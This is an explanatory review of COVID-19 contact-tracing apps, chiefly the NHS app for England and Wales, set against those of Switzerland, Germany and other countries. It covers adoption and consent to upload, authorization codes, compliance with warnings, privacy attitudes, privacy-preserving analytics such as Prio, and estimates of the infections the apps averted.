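England and Wales had 59.9 million people in late 2020, of whom 47.5 million were old enough to use the app. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 82% of those people had a smartphone and that 87% of smartphones supported the Apple–Google framework, which left about 34 million possible users. People downloaded the app onto 21 million phones, and about 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used it regularly. About 26 million people could not use the app, compared with 17 million who could have but did not use it regularly.

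The count of regular users is uncertain. It is the number of phones that sent the health service a daily packet of data, including phones whose owners had paused tracing. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reported that some packets went missing or arrived twice until a software update on 17 December 2020. The count then settled at about 13.5 million, or 23% of the population. Between 71% and 88% of active users had tracing switched on during the app's first year, and the share generally fell over that time.

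Other countries lost users at this stage too. In a Belgian survey, 12% of the people not using the national app had downloaded it but never activated it, according to *Reasons for Nonuse, Discontinuation of Use, and Acceptance of Additional Functionalities*. Some people had good reasons to turn their app off. Swiss hospitals worried that staff who cared for COVID-19 patients in protective gear would get constant warnings, and some asked employees to turn the app off at work, according to a review of Swiss press reports in von Wyl (2021), *Challenges for Nontechnical Implementation of Digital Proximity Tracing During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

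### Why coverage enters squared

An app can register a contact only if both people have it. If a share *p* of the population uses the app, and users meet non-users as readily as they meet one another, each person in a contact has the app with probability *p*, so both have it in *p* × *p* of contacts. That is 7.8% of contacts when *p* is 28%, and it would be 36% if *p* were 60%, so about twice as many users would give more than four times the coverage.

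Anna also has to agree to the upload. Wymant and colleagues reported that 72% of app users who tested positive agreed, while Kendall and colleagues later put the figure at 40–55%. The table shows how these losses combine in England and Wales. For tracing, the table uses 88%, the highest share Kendall and colleagues measured.

| Assumption | Share of contacts in which an infected person's upload could reach the other person |
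| --- | --- |
| 28% of people use the app | 7.8% |
| ... and 72% of infected users consent to upload | 5.6% |
| ... and 88% of users have tracing switched on | 4.4% |
| The same, but with 40–55% consent | 2.4–3.3% |

These figures assume that people mix evenly, that infected people are as likely as anyone else to use the app, that phones detect every contact, and that everyone who is infected tests positive. The last assumption is clearly wrong. Kendall and colleagues cite estimates by the UK's statistics office that 1.5 to 3 times as many people were infected as were officially recorded. If app users were no more likely than others to get tested, only one third to two thirds of their infections could have led to an upload. That would reduce coverage to about 1% to 3% of contacts.

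Uneven mixing probably raised the share of contacts in which both people had the app. In the middle half of local authorities, between 24% and 32% of people used the app, and use probably varied more between circles of friends and colleagues. As an extreme example, suppose that all the users belonged to one half of the population, 56% of that half had the app, and the two halves never met. Both people would then have the app in 16% of all contacts, twice the share under even mixing. Real clustering must have been much weaker than this.

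The app was useful even at low coverage, because a warning that prevents one infection also prevents those that would have followed. Wymant and colleagues estimated that the app averted hundreds of thousands of cases by the end of 2020.

### How many patients agreed to upload

The gap between 72% and 40–55% is large, and the two studies share several authors. Wymant and colleagues covered the app's first three months, while Kendall and colleagues covered its first year, including those months, so a later fall in willingness to upload probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

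Differences in the data may explain some of the gap between the two estimates. The 72% comes mostly from the period when data packets were going missing or arriving twice. In the later figures, a user who recorded positive tests on several days could count as several cases, because the health service, to protect privacy, could not link one day's packet from a phone to the next. If the consent estimate relies on those counts, it is too low, and the error grew as home tests became common in 2021. The true rate for late 2020 may therefore lie between the two estimates, and 72% is best treated as the upper end.

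The app asked for consent only after a positive test. Wymant and colleagues considered asking at registration and letting users opt out later, which they assumed would raise consent to 95%. If users and non-users mixed evenly, this would increase coverage from 5.6% to 7.4% without adding users. But people would agree to release their keys before they knew they were infected or whom they had recently met.

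### Getting permission to upload

To prevent false warnings, most countries required users to get authorization for an upload after testing positive. *Toward a Common Performance and Effectiveness Terminology for Digital Proximity Tracing Applications* describes three ways of doing this. In Germany and Belgium, users could register a test in the app, and the app showed them the result and automatically authorized the upload if it was positive. Switzerland and Portugal used only codes that patients got from the health authorities and typed in. Other countries let patients get authorization through a national online health system.

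A code can undermine the privacy of the upload. If the health authority records which patient received which code, and the server records which keys arrived with each code, anyone with both records can link Anna's name to her keys. A cryptographic tool called an anonymous credential would prevent this by letting Anna's phone prove that she had a valid authorization without revealing which one.

Troncoso and colleagues wrote that anonymous credentials were impractical in most countries because they required a highly digitized health system. Many health services had a few disconnected databases, some had no computerized records at all, and their staff could not contact patients digitally. A nurse can read out a short code over the phone, but an anonymous credential requires the authority's computers to exchange data with the patient's phone. Even an anonymous credential would not have hidden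 upload times or internet addresses, so most apps settled for simple codes.

Troncoso and colleagues concluded that the least reliable steps were getting the code to the patient and having warned users contact the health service. In most countries, both required manual work. Health workers had to fit these tasks into their existing routines, which caused delays and misunderstandings. The team thought these problems could lead users to abandon the app and the public to think it didn't work.

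Estonia avoided codes by connecting its app to the national health records, which already held test results. Patients had to confirm their infection by logging in with secure identification. The system offered several forms, but some patients had none of them and could not warn others through the app. Troncoso and colleagues called this login the limiting factor in Estonia.

In Switzerland, the weak point was the health offices of the 26 cantons. Laboratories and doctors had two hours to report a positive test to the canton's chief physician, whose office was supposed to create a code and send it to the patient. The patient then had 24 hours to enter it before it expired. From August 2020, newspapers reported that some patients had waited a long time for their codes. Von Wyl found that laboratories could not always meet the two-hour limit when they had many tests. Some cantonal physicians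 doubted that the app was useful and saw it as extra work.

Until October 2020, patients in Zurich got their codes through the staff who traced contacts by phone. According to *Adherence and Association of Digital Proximity Tracing App Notifications*, the tracer asked during the first call whether the patient needed a code, then passed the request to a colleague and went on to phone the patient's contacts. The app took a few hours to send warnings, so the tracer could often reach people first. The app was meant to keep working when tracers had too many cases to handle, but it could not send a warning until a tracer had arranged a code.

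### Zurich from test to quarantine

*A Data-Driven Simulation of the Exposure Notification Cascade for Digital Contact Tracing* (Menges, Aschmann et al., 2021) traces the steps from positive test to quarantine recommendation in the canton of Zurich. In September 2020, 1,923 people there tested positive. The paper estimates that 537 of them had the app and that 324 of those, or 60%, entered a code. Their uploads sent warnings to roughly 1,374 people. Of these, 722 called the official information line, which advised 170 of them to quarantine.

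The researchers knew how many people had called, but had to estimate how many had received a warning. In a separate study of Zurich residents, 53% of the people the app warned had called the line. That study was small, and the true share could have been anywhere from 27% to 79%. People could also get a free test or stay at home without calling, so people other than the 170 may also have acted on a warning.

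Then new cases in Switzerland rose from a few hundred a day in September to about 10,000 a day in October, and both the information line and the offices that issued codes fell behind. In the second half of October, only 37% of infected app users in Zurich entered a code. The margins of error are wide, from 40% to 97% for September and from 22% to 61% for late October. But the national estimates, for which the number of codes entered was known exactly, also fell, from 58% to 43%.

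Sharing did not improve in later waves. According to *Performance of the Swiss Digital Contact-Tracing App Over Various SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic Waves*, about 60% of infected app users did not or could not share their result during the Alpha wave, and about 80% during Delta and Omicron. These figures may be too high because they rest on a high estimate of how many infected people had the app. They also don't distinguish people who chose not to warn others from people who never got a code. Von Wyl cites an early report that authorities had issued about 50% more codes than patients entered, so about a third went unused, at least partly because entering them was voluntary.

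### Staying at home

Health authorities could not see whom a decentralized app had warned, so they had little direct evidence of who complied. Wymant and colleagues found that British surveys of compliance disagreed widely. In one, only 11% of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, although 65% of respondents intended to follow them. Later surveys put adherence above 80%. For their central estimate, the researchers assumed that 45.5% of warned users would comply fully and 31% partly, with partial compliance half as effective. Under these assumptions, quarantine would prevent 61% (45.5% + half of 31%) of the infections it would prevent if every warned user complied fully.

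App warnings also carried less legal force. In England and Wales, people had a legal duty to isolate if a health authority told them to, but not if they had received only an app warning. Swiss tracers could order a contact into quarantine, and employees then received compensation for lost pay. The Swiss app's information line could only recommend quarantine, and cantonal physicians faced legal obstacles to ordering it on the basis of an app warning. So if Ben was an hourly worker there, he would be compensated for quarantining on a tracer's order but would lose wages if he quarantined because of an app warning alone. This difference was partly a policy choice, since England's app offered users a way to claim isolation payments.

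The warnings may also have led some people to stop using the app. In one week of July 2021, the app for England and Wales sent isolation alerts to more than 600,000 people, and newspapers began writing about a "pingdemic". The number of phones with tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September. Kendall and colleagues thought the bad press might be the reason, but most restrictions also ended in July, and people may have lost interest.

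### How many people used the apps elsewhere

Naous, Bonner and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mass Adoption of Contact Tracing Apps*, collected adoption figures for several countries in autumn 2020. The table also includes Wymant and colleagues' figure for England and Wales.

| Country | Where matching happened | Users as a share of the population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | Central server | about 42% |
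| Australia | Central server | about 28% |
| England and Wales | Phone | 28% |
| Germany | Phone | about 21% |
| Switzerland | Phone | about 17% |
| Italy | Phone | about 14% |
| France | Central server | about 3% |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because some countries counted active users and others probably counted downloads. In mid-October 2020, for example, the Swiss app had 2.5 million downloads, equal to 29% of the population, but only 1.67 million active users, or 19%. Troncoso and colleagues also listed Finland and Ireland among the countries with reasonably high adoption, without giving figures.

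Singapore's 42% is from when installing TraceTogether was still voluntary, though people could already use it to check in to shops and workplaces. Later figures are less comparable because they include Bluetooth tokens and, from May 2021, people who needed TraceTogether to enter most public places.

England was in between. When venues reopened in spring 2021, visitors had to leave their contact details, and scanning a code with the app was a convenient way to do it. By early July, the number of active users had risen from about 13.5 million to 18 million, or 38% of people over 16. The number of phones with tracing switched on never exceeded 13.9 million, so not all of these users helped to trace contacts.

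Centralized apps had both the highest and the lowest adoption in the table, so centralization can't have been the main reason for the differences. The countries also differed in how much people trusted the government, how bad the epidemic was when the app came out, and how well the app worked on iPhones.

### Whether privacy brought in users

Supporters of decentralized apps had argued in April 2020 that people would install an app only if it protected their privacy. Experiments that spring gave this claim little support. In a May experiment reported in *Citizens’ Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps* (Horvath, Banducci and James, 2020), 1,504 people in the UK saw pairs of imaginary apps and said which they would install. They chose a centralized app run by the National Health Service in 56% of its comparisons, a decentralized app in 48% and a centralized app run by the government in 46%. Having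 people read about data breaches beforehand made almost no difference. Respondents seem to have cared more about who ran the app than about where it stored data. However, the experiment did not offer a decentralized app run by the health service, which is what England and Wales eventually got.

Li, King and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Is Not Risk-Free*, asked 208 online workers in the United States about six app designs. The most popular was a centralized app that also published the public places where infected users had been, which 55% said they would install. Only 29% would install a decentralized app without location data, the design closest to the Apple–Google system. The location data explained part of this gap, but respondents still preferred centralized designs after the researchers accounted for it. The researchers probably helped the centralized apps by telling respondents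 that "tech-savvy users" of decentralized apps could learn the identities of infected people nearby, while assuming that nobody would hack the central server. The roughly one quarter of respondents who were unlikely to install any of the apps preferred decentralized designs.

A later German study was more favourable to the privacy-preserving design. Naous and colleagues surveyed 300 people after Germany's app came out and found that their preferences broadly matched the app. They also concluded that extra functions, such as venue check-in, would be important for attracting more users. England's experience in 2021 supports this with evidence of people's actual behaviour.

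Once the apps were available, many people who avoided them still gave privacy as a reason, including in countries with decentralized apps:

- In Belgium, 29% of people who had not installed the app were worried about privacy, and 31% saw no advantage in it.
- In the United States, 47% of people who had not downloaded an app mentioned privacy and 46% did not trust the government to collect personal data, according to *Drivers of downloading and reasons for not downloading COVID-19 contact tracing*.
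- In Australia, whose app was centralized, 25% of people who refused it or were undecided gave privacy as their main reason, according to *Concerns and Misconceptions About the Australian Government’s COVIDSafe App*.

The surveys show that people still worried a lot despite decentralization, but they used different questions, so they don't show that decentralized apps worried people more. According to *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, 27% of people in a December 2020 UK survey who had heard of the app did not intend to download it. Their most common reason was not wanting to be tracked, although the app did not track users' locations.

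Exley, Boadu and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App*, followed opinion for longer, surveying smartphone users in England and Wales eight times between October 2020 and December 2021. They started with 2,023 people and added 1,198 in July 2021. The share who supported the app fell from 56% to 29%, although the matching stayed on the phone throughout. Support was closely tied to trust in the government's ability to control the virus. Worry about privacy was the main reason people gave for not downloading the app, while those who removed it often said it wasn't useful.

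About half of the respondents had the app installed throughout its first year, so use did not fall as much as support. The study can't show whether a centralized app would have done worse. Decentralization may have helped by avoiding a scandal like Singapore's over police access, or by persuading experts to recommend the apps. But there is no direct evidence that it increased the number of users, because nobody offered comparable groups the same working app with and without a central server and counted the installs.

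Troncoso and colleagues were surprised that privacy worried so many people despite their efforts to protect it. They thought that only experts understood the protections, and that the public fight over the two designs might have added to the confusion. Most users couldn't check what the app did, and almost every other app on their phones collected data about them, so they had to rely on their opinion of the people behind it. Using the December 2020 survey, Dowthwaite, Wagner and colleagues (2022) found in *The relationship between trust and attitudes towards the COVID-19 digital contact-tracing app* that people trusted the app more if they trusted the health service, the government, the technology companies and the private contractors involved. The decentralized design was meant to reduce the need for that trust, but people who couldn't verify the design still had to trust those organizations.

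## Collecting statistics without collecting contact records

A decentralized app withheld contact records from health authorities, which also denied them most of the evidence of whether the app worked. Troncoso and colleagues considered it a success that nobody could use their system for anything except notifying contacts. But evaluating an app is a separate purpose that also requires data.

By 1 September 2020, people had downloaded Germany's Corona-Warn-App 17.8 million times, and its hotline had given out 2,549 codes for reporting a positive test. According to Science Media Center's *Was haben Corona-Apps bisher gebracht?*, it was unclear how many patients had used those codes. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, did not publish how many others had reported a result after scanning a QR code. In *Digitales Contact Tracing*, Jahnel, Gerhardus and Wienert called this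 a dilemma because strong data protection was supposed to make the app widely acceptable but left so few ways to collect data that researchers could say very little about the app's effectiveness or risks.

Health authorities responded by adding separate channels for statistics. Phones still did their own matching, but they also reported a few facts about what the app had done.

### Daily packets in England and Wales

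Each phone running the NHS app sent a daily packet of data, which the health service used to count regular users. According to Ferretti and colleagues, the packet showed whether the app had warned its user that day. It also included the phone's model and operating system version, the user's local authority and their postcode district, an area with about 20,000 people on average. Other data let analysts count positive tests and phones with tracing switched on. The Information Commissioner, the UK's data-protection regulator, approved the list of fields and published it.

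The secondary attack rate, the share of warned people who turn out to be infected, was hard to calculate because nobody could link a phone's daily packets to follow each warned person for a few weeks. The phone therefore did part of the linking. When a user recorded a positive test, the data showed whether the app had recently warned them, but not on which day.

Wymant and colleagues used a model to fill that gap. Suppose the app warns 1,000 people on Monday and 2,000 on Tuesday, and that infected people are equally likely to test positive one or two days after their warning. Wednesday's positive tests then come from half of the infected people in each group, so the expected number is the attack rate times 1,500 (half of 1,000 plus half of 2,000). If 90 recently warned people test positive on Wednesday, the attack rate is 6%. The researchers also got 6% with real data from December 2020 and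 January 2021 and a more realistic spread of delays. Other plausible assumptions gave between 5% and 7%.

Kendall and colleagues used only iPhone data for this calculation because the daily number of packets from Android phones fluctuated for unknown reasons. Before version 4.1, the December 2020 update, some packets were also missing or duplicated, and without user identifiers analysts could not simply delete the duplicates. For the weeks before that update, Kendall and colleagues had to use the earlier study's single estimate of the attack rate. After it, they could estimate how the rate changed over time.

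Before showing a warning, each phone sent a central server a request for permission, which gave the health service another way to count warnings. Wymant and colleagues used the number of requests to estimate how many warnings the app sent. Each request also revealed to the server that some phone was about to show a warning, which the basic DP-3T protocol would have kept private.

These counts were good enough to show the effect of a change in settings. After version 3.9 came out on 29 October 2020, each user who tested positive triggered 2.9 times as many warnings as before. Over the app's first year, Kendall and colleagues counted about 2.1 million positive tests and 7 million warnings, or 3.3 warnings per positive test.

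The packets revealed much less about what people did after a warning. Kendall and colleagues could not tell who stayed at home, how many warned users had also heard from a human tracer or a friend, or whether any had deleted the app between their warning and their positive test. Following Wymant and colleagues, they assumed that before the Delta variant a warning cut the average user's risky contacts by about 60%, but they considered anything from 38% to 82% plausible. Such assumptions are one reason estimates of the cases averted range so widely.

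### Germany's data donation and surveys

In Germany, users could choose whether to send statistics. According to Basic Tutorials, a technology website, a dialog box asked them to donate data. Those who agreed sent their risk status (green for low, red for high) and could add their age and state. They could change this choice later in the settings.

*The German COVID-19 Digital Contact Tracing App* (Ellmann, Maryschok et al., 2022) puts the share of users who donated data at 58.6%. The published number of red warnings covers only these donors, so estimating the national total requires scaling it up and assuming that other users received warnings as often. If the app warned 10% of donors but only 5% of other users, perhaps because more of the others had switched tracing off, scaling up would overstate the total by 26%. The published series also began only about a year after the app's launch,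 so Ellmann and colleagues had to estimate earlier warnings from the number of recorded cases.

A count of red warnings doesn't show what people did about them, so the authorities also surveyed users online. The donated data and the survey made a first official assessment possible, according to *One year Corona Warn App*, a retrospective by CISPA, the German research centre where one of DP-3T's designers worked. The assessment found that more than 110,000 users had tested positive after a warning. This is evidence that warnings reached infected people, but not that the warnings caused them to get tested, since some would have developed symptoms or heard directly from the person who exposed them.

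Ellmann and colleagues used an estimate that 87% of users with a red warning took a test. Such figures need caution when they rely on survey answers, because people may not report sensitive behaviour accurately. Springer Nature Communities' *Tracking a tracing app* describes how one German research team dealt with this problem. The app was designed not to track people, so to find out who used it, the team surveyed volunteers who also let the researchers track them.

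### Adding up numbers that nobody can read

In England, the server received each phone's packet without a name attached. Apple and Google built a system for US states that also hid the individual reports. The companies' *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes how a state could learn, for example, how many phones had shown a warning without anyone learning which ones. The system worked only if both the state's health authority and the phone's owner had opted in. It used Prio, a method that the Stanford cryptographers Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017.

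Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have all opted in, and the question is whether their phones showed a warning today. Ben's and Carla's did, so their phones each hold a 1, while Anna's holds a 0. Each phone splits its number into two shares. It picks a random number as the first share and subtracts it from the true value to get the second. To keep the example small, all arithmetic here uses only the last two digits, so 0 − 37 becomes 63 and 134 becomes 34. (The real system uses a much larger modulus.)

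| Phone | True value | Share for server 1 (random) | Share for server 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna's | 0 | 37 | 63 |
| Ben's | 1 | 82 | 19 |
| Carla's | 1 | 15 | 86 |
| Total | 2 | 34 | 68 |

Each server adds up the shares it receives and passes on only the total. The two totals add up to 102, which becomes 2, the number of phones that showed a warning. Server 2 receives Ben's share, 19, but this doesn't reveal whether his phone showed a warning. His phone would have sent 19 if it held a 1 and had picked 82, or if it held a 0 and had picked 81, and both random numbers were equally likely.

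The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a US nonprofit, ran the first server, and the National Cancer Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), ran the second. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, combined the totals and showed the results to the states. Phones encrypted one share for each server and sent both to Apple or Google, which could not read them. The companies checked that each report came from a genuine phone, removed its internet address and exact upload time, and forwarded the shares to the servers in batches.

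Even a correct total can give someone away. If Carla sees that the total is 2 and knows that her own phone showed a warning, she can work out that exactly one of the other two did. Each phone therefore adds noise before it splits its value, by flipping a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0 with a small probability:

`probability of a flip = 1 / (e^ε + 1)`

Apple and Google set ε, the privacy parameter, to 8, which makes the flip probability about 1 in 3,000. If 5,000 of 100,000 phones showed a warning, about 32 of the other 95,000 would wrongly report a 1 and about two of the 5,000 would wrongly report a 0, so the expected total is 5,030. Because the flip probability is known, MITRE's side of the system can correct for it, which leaves a typical error of about six phones.

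With so few flips, a single report would have little protection if anyone could read it, so the protection comes from adding it to many others. Apple and Google measured this protection with differential privacy, which limits the factor by which one phone's data can change the probability of any published result. Apart from a one in 100,000 chance that the limit fails, they could guarantee a factor of at most about 1.2 for a million phones and 2.3 for 100,000. For 10,000 phones, the guaranteed limit was almost 3,000, hardly better than for one phone's noisy report on its own. The noise therefore gives users in a small group little protection, and they have to rely on the servers to release only totals.

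### What the two servers have to be trusted with

The arrangement assumes that ISRG and NIH do not pool their shares. If they did, they could add Ben's 82 and 19 and recover his 1, though they would probably still need Apple's or Google's help to link the report to Ben's phone. No cryptography prevents the two from colluding, so users have to trust that at least one of them will refuse. Choosing a nonprofit and a government agency makes collusion less likely, but both are subject to American courts.

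The operators also had to prevent anyone else from getting both shares. According to *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022), an account by an ISRG engineer, they ran one server on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's. To fetch a file from the other cloud, a server had to exchange credentials four times, and a mistake in configuring any of these exchanges could have opened a security hole that undermined the cryptography.

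Because the reports are hidden, a faulty or malicious phone could send 1,000 instead of 1 and no server would detect it. Each phone attaches a proof that its value is 0 or 1, using the fact that *x* × (*x* − 1) equals zero only when *x* is 0 or 1. The phone encodes *x* in one polynomial and *x* − 1 in another, and gives each server a share of both and of their product. The servers treat the product as zero wherever the polynomials encode a value, then check at a random point that the first two polynomials multiply to the third. A value of 1,000 would almost certainly fail this test, and the test reveals nothing else to the servers about the values that pass. MITRE discards a batch if the two servers disagree about which reports passed.

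A phone can still send a false 1 in place of a 0, but this changes the count by only one. An error at a server is more serious. If NIH's total in the example were 69 instead of 68, the result would be 3, with no sign of an error. According to Geoghegan, this made the system hard to debug because a corrupted intermediate result, by design, looks just like a valid one. A full test required two phones and the servers of at least three organizations, and engineers had to use special versions of the app without noise to get predictable results.

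By June 2021, ISRG had nevertheless used the system to process more than two billion values from phones in 11 states and Washington, D.C., according to *ISRG Prio Services for Preserving Privacy in COVID-19 EN Apps* (Aas and Gran, 2021). Like Germany's data donation, the system covered only people who had agreed to take part. Its designers also had to choose the questions and the ranges of possible answers in advance, because nobody could go back to the individual reports to answer new questions.

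### Seven million warned contacts

Ferretti and colleagues' study depended on the individual exposure measurements that the NHS app sent when it warned someone. If Ben spent an afternoon with Anna, his phone sent a separate packet for each window of up to 30 minutes that was risky enough to trigger a warning. Each packet contained the date, the duration and a measure of how close he had been to her. If he reported a positive test within 14 days of the exposure, his phone sent the same packets again with a flag. The researchers could match the two sets to tell which windows belonged to people who later tested positive.

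They still had to work out which windows belonged to the same person. They looked for days on which only one user with a particular phone model, operating system version, postcode district and local authority had received a warning, and attributed all matching packets to that user. They kept 60% of the packets this way and discarded the rest, which probably came more often from people with common phones and from days with many warnings.

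This method shows that the packets were not perfectly anonymous. If 23% of people in an average postcode district used the app, there would be about 4,600 users. Someone who knew that Ben was the only one of them with a rare phone could find out whether the app had warned him, but only with access to the data, which the UK Health Security Agency restricts for privacy reasons. The American system would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped the researchers from grouping the windows.

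The resulting data covered about 7 million warned contacts, 23 million hours of exposure and 240,000 positive tests. For short exposures, the probability that a contact caught the virus and reported it rose by 1.1 percentage points per hour. It kept rising, but more slowly, for exposures lasting up to several days, so someone who had already spent a day with an infected relative could still benefit from keeping away.

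Warned contacts had spent a median of 40 minutes near the infected person, but the median for exposures that led to infection was six hours. About 82% of the transmissions the app traced came from exposures of more than an hour. Warning only people exposed for that long would have caught those transmissions with fewer than half as many warnings. People exposed for eight hours or more in one day, whom the researchers took to be mostly household members, accounted for 6% of contacts but 41% of transmissions.

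Health authorities set their thresholds in 2020 with little evidence, and these results could have helped them choose better ones. But the study came out in December 2023, almost two years after its last data were collected. Ferretti and colleagues thought that, with enough preparation, researchers could do a similar analysis within weeks of a new pathogen appearing.

The 1.1% figure understates the true risk because many infected users did not take a test or did not report the result. People may also have been more likely to test if they knew the infected person, which would make long exposures look more dangerous than they were. The app recorded nothing about ventilation, vaccination or whether people met indoors, so the results are averages over very different situations.

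### Questions that need linked records

Counts and unlinked packets were enough to estimate how many people the apps warned, what share of them tested positive and how well the risk score predicted infection, all without a list of who had met whom. Tracing a chain of infection requires such a list. The NHS app's packets about Ben's exposure showed only whether Anna's infectiousness at the time was standard or high. Researchers could not tell whether Ben and Carla had been near the same patient, so they could not look for clusters as BlueTrace's operator could.

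The researchers also could not follow anyone over time. A user whom the app warned in May and again in November appeared in the study as two people. Finding out whether people who ignored one warning also ignored the next would have required a lasting identifier, or volunteers who agreed to be followed. Ferretti and colleagues suggested relying more on human tracers to learn the circumstances of an exposure, since tracers can ask a patient where a meeting took place. They also recommended that tracers record the answers more systematically.

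## What the apps achieved

Calculating how many infections an app prevented requires an estimate of how many people would have caught the virus without it. The most detailed estimates come from England and Wales. Wymant and colleagues estimated that the app averted several hundred thousand cases in its first three months, and Kendall and colleagues estimated about one million in its first year. Neither group had a randomized trial, so both had to make assumptions about how warned people behaved and how the epidemic would have developed without the app.

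### Two estimates for late 2020

Between the launch on 24 September and the end of December 2020, about 560,000 app users tested positive, and roughly 400,000 of them agreed to warn their contacts. The app sent about 1.7 million warnings, or 4.4 for each person who agreed. Human tracers reached an average of 1.8 contacts per case. About 6% of the people the app warned later reported a positive test, compared with 6.9% of the close contacts tracers found in December and January. The app was therefore about as good as a tracer at identifying people who might be infected, although it probably reached more people outside the patient's household.

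Wymant and colleagues made their first estimate by multiplying five numbers:

`cases averted = warnings × secondary attack rate × share of transmission still preventable × effect of quarantine × size of the chain`

Multiplying the first two gives the number of infected people whom the app warned, about 102,000 (6% of 1.7 million). The third depends on how early the warning arrives, since it can't prevent infections that Ben has already caused. By December, the average warning arrived when about 90% of transmission was still to come. For the fourth, the researchers assumed that quarantine was 61% as effective as it would have been with full compliance. The fifth is the number of people who would have caught the virus from Ben, directly or through others.

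The warnings averted an estimated 284,000 cases, or 2.8 for every infected person warned. If 90% of transmission had been preventable throughout the period, the warnings would have done as much good as completely isolating 56,000 infected people, each of whom would otherwise have had to start a chain of about five cases to reach the total. So the estimate depends heavily on how long the chains would have been. The researchers assumed that outbreaks in different areas did not mix and that extra cases would not have changed the course of the epidemic. But local restrictions often became stricter as cases rose, which would have cut some chains short. If so, the estimate is too high.

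The second estimate uses differences in app use across the 338 local authority areas of England and Wales. If the app worked, areas with more users should have had fewer cases. But the app was more popular in rural and better-off areas, where the virus may have spread differently anyway. Wymant and colleagues therefore compared each area only with bordering areas that had a similar number of cases per person before the launch. They also adjusted for income, poverty and how rural each area was. In these comparisons, cases were 2.3% lower for every additional percentage point of the population that used the app, while the first method implied a reduction of only 0.8%.

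The researchers calculated how many cases each area would have had if only 15% of its people had used the app, because they assumed that it had a negligible effect below that level. In an area where 28% used it, usage 13 percentage points lower would have meant about 35% more cases (e^(0.023 × 13) ≈ 1.35). By this method, the app averted an estimated 594,000 cases across England and Wales.

People in areas with many users might also have been more careful in other ways. To check for this, the researchers ran a placebo test on cases from before the launch, which the app can't have affected. These cases did correlate with later app use, so something else was influencing both. The correlation disappeared once the researchers compared only areas in the same fifth of the ranking by earlier cases, but sorting areas this way is bound to remove most of the differences in earlier cases. The test therefore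 doesn't rule out that people in high-use areas were more careful in November and December, for example by following lockdown rules more strictly.

Other versions of the comparison, which covered only England, gave reductions of 2.8% to 4.4% per percentage point. Adjusting for how well human tracers performed locally did not change the conclusion. But in one version, areas with more users had slightly more cases in the app's first weeks.

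Wymant and colleagues thought the true effect probably lay between their two main estimates. The statistical estimate is too high if the matching failed to remove all other differences between areas. The modelling estimate counts only the effect of warnings, so it is too low if users also kept further apart because they knew the app was measuring distance.

The table shows both estimates and Kendall and colleagues' later one. The ranges for the modelling estimates come from varying the assumptions, while those for the matched-neighbours estimates are statistical confidence intervals.

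| Period and method | Cases averted | Deaths averted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October–December 2020, modelling | 284,000 (108,000–450,000) | 4,200 (1,600–6,600) |
| October–December 2020, matched neighbours | 594,000 (317,000–914,000) | 8,700 (4,700–13,500) |
| September 2020–September 2021, modelling | 1 million (450,000–1.4 million) | 9,600 (4,600–13,000) |

### How low coverage could avert 13% of cases

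England and Wales recorded about 1.9 million cases from October to December 2020. If the app prevented another 284,000, it averted 13% of the cases that would have occurred without it. If it prevented 594,000, it averted 24%. Reductions this large are possible even though the app's warnings could reach only about 6% of an infected person's contacts, and probably fewer, because preventing one infection also prevents the later infections it would have led to.

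Suppose the app prevents 2% of infections in each round of transmission, and the epidemic would have stayed level without it. A round takes about five and a half days, so there are about 16 from October to December. Cases are 2% lower in the first round, about 4% lower in the second and 28% lower in the sixteenth (1 − 0.98^16), which makes the total for the period 15% lower. The reduction is larger in a growing epidemic, because most cases come after the effect has built up, and smaller in a shrinking one.

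The same compounding makes the estimates sensitive to small changes in the app's assumed effect. If the app prevented 1% of infections in each round instead of 2%, total infections would fall by only about 8%, and the available quarantine data aren't enough to tell which rate is right.

### The threshold change of October 2020

The change of settings in late October 2020 nearly tripled the number of warnings per positive test. Kendall and colleagues described the change as an unintended experiment. If warnings prevented infections, the benefit from each user should have risen too.

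The estimated number of cases averted rose by a factor of 2.8 in the model and 2.4 in the comparison of neighbouring areas. The increase in the model is not independent evidence, though, because the model multiplies the number of warnings by four other numbers, so more warnings automatically produce a higher estimate.

The comparison of neighbouring areas didn't use the number of warnings, so the increase it found in the app's effect is better evidence. Each additional percentage point of users went with 1.1% fewer cases before the change and 2.7% fewer after it. But the margins of error, from almost zero to 2.1% before and from 1.8% to 3.6% after, overlap, so there may have been little or no increase. Another version of the analysis, which compared pairs of areas, found a slightly larger effect before the change than after it, although its margins of error were wide.

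The new threshold also applied everywhere at once, so no areas kept the old one for comparison. A national lockdown, the Christmas holidays and the spread of the more infectious Alpha variant all fell in the following two months. If people in high-use areas responded to any of these differently from people in neighbouring areas, the app would seem to have become more effective even if it hadn't.

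### The first year and the "pingdemic"

To assess the app's whole first year, Kendall and colleagues used only the modelling method. They could not extend the comparison of neighbouring areas beyond 2020, because people travelled more between areas once restrictions eased, and because vaccination and past infections had left some areas with more immunity than others.

The model assumes that a warning cut the average user's risky contacts by 60% until mid-May 2021, when the Delta variant took over, and by 40% afterwards. From August, the government no longer asked fully vaccinated contacts to isolate, only to take a test. By the model's estimate, the app averted about one million cases, 44,000 hospitalizations and 9,600 deaths.

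The app was most valuable in the autumn and winter before most people were vaccinated, because most of the deaths it averted must have been before the Delta wave. By the time of Delta, many people had been vaccinated, and the researchers estimated that only 0.2% of recorded cases ended in death, compared with 1.5% before the Alpha wave and 1.9% during it. Even if half of the million averted cases would have occurred in the Delta wave, they would account for only about 1,000 of the averted deaths.

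The estimate also assumes that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the app. If more cases had led to an earlier or longer lockdown, part of the app's benefit might have been a shorter lockdown rather than fewer infections. Kendall and colleagues warned that this makes their results hard to use in a cost-benefit analysis.

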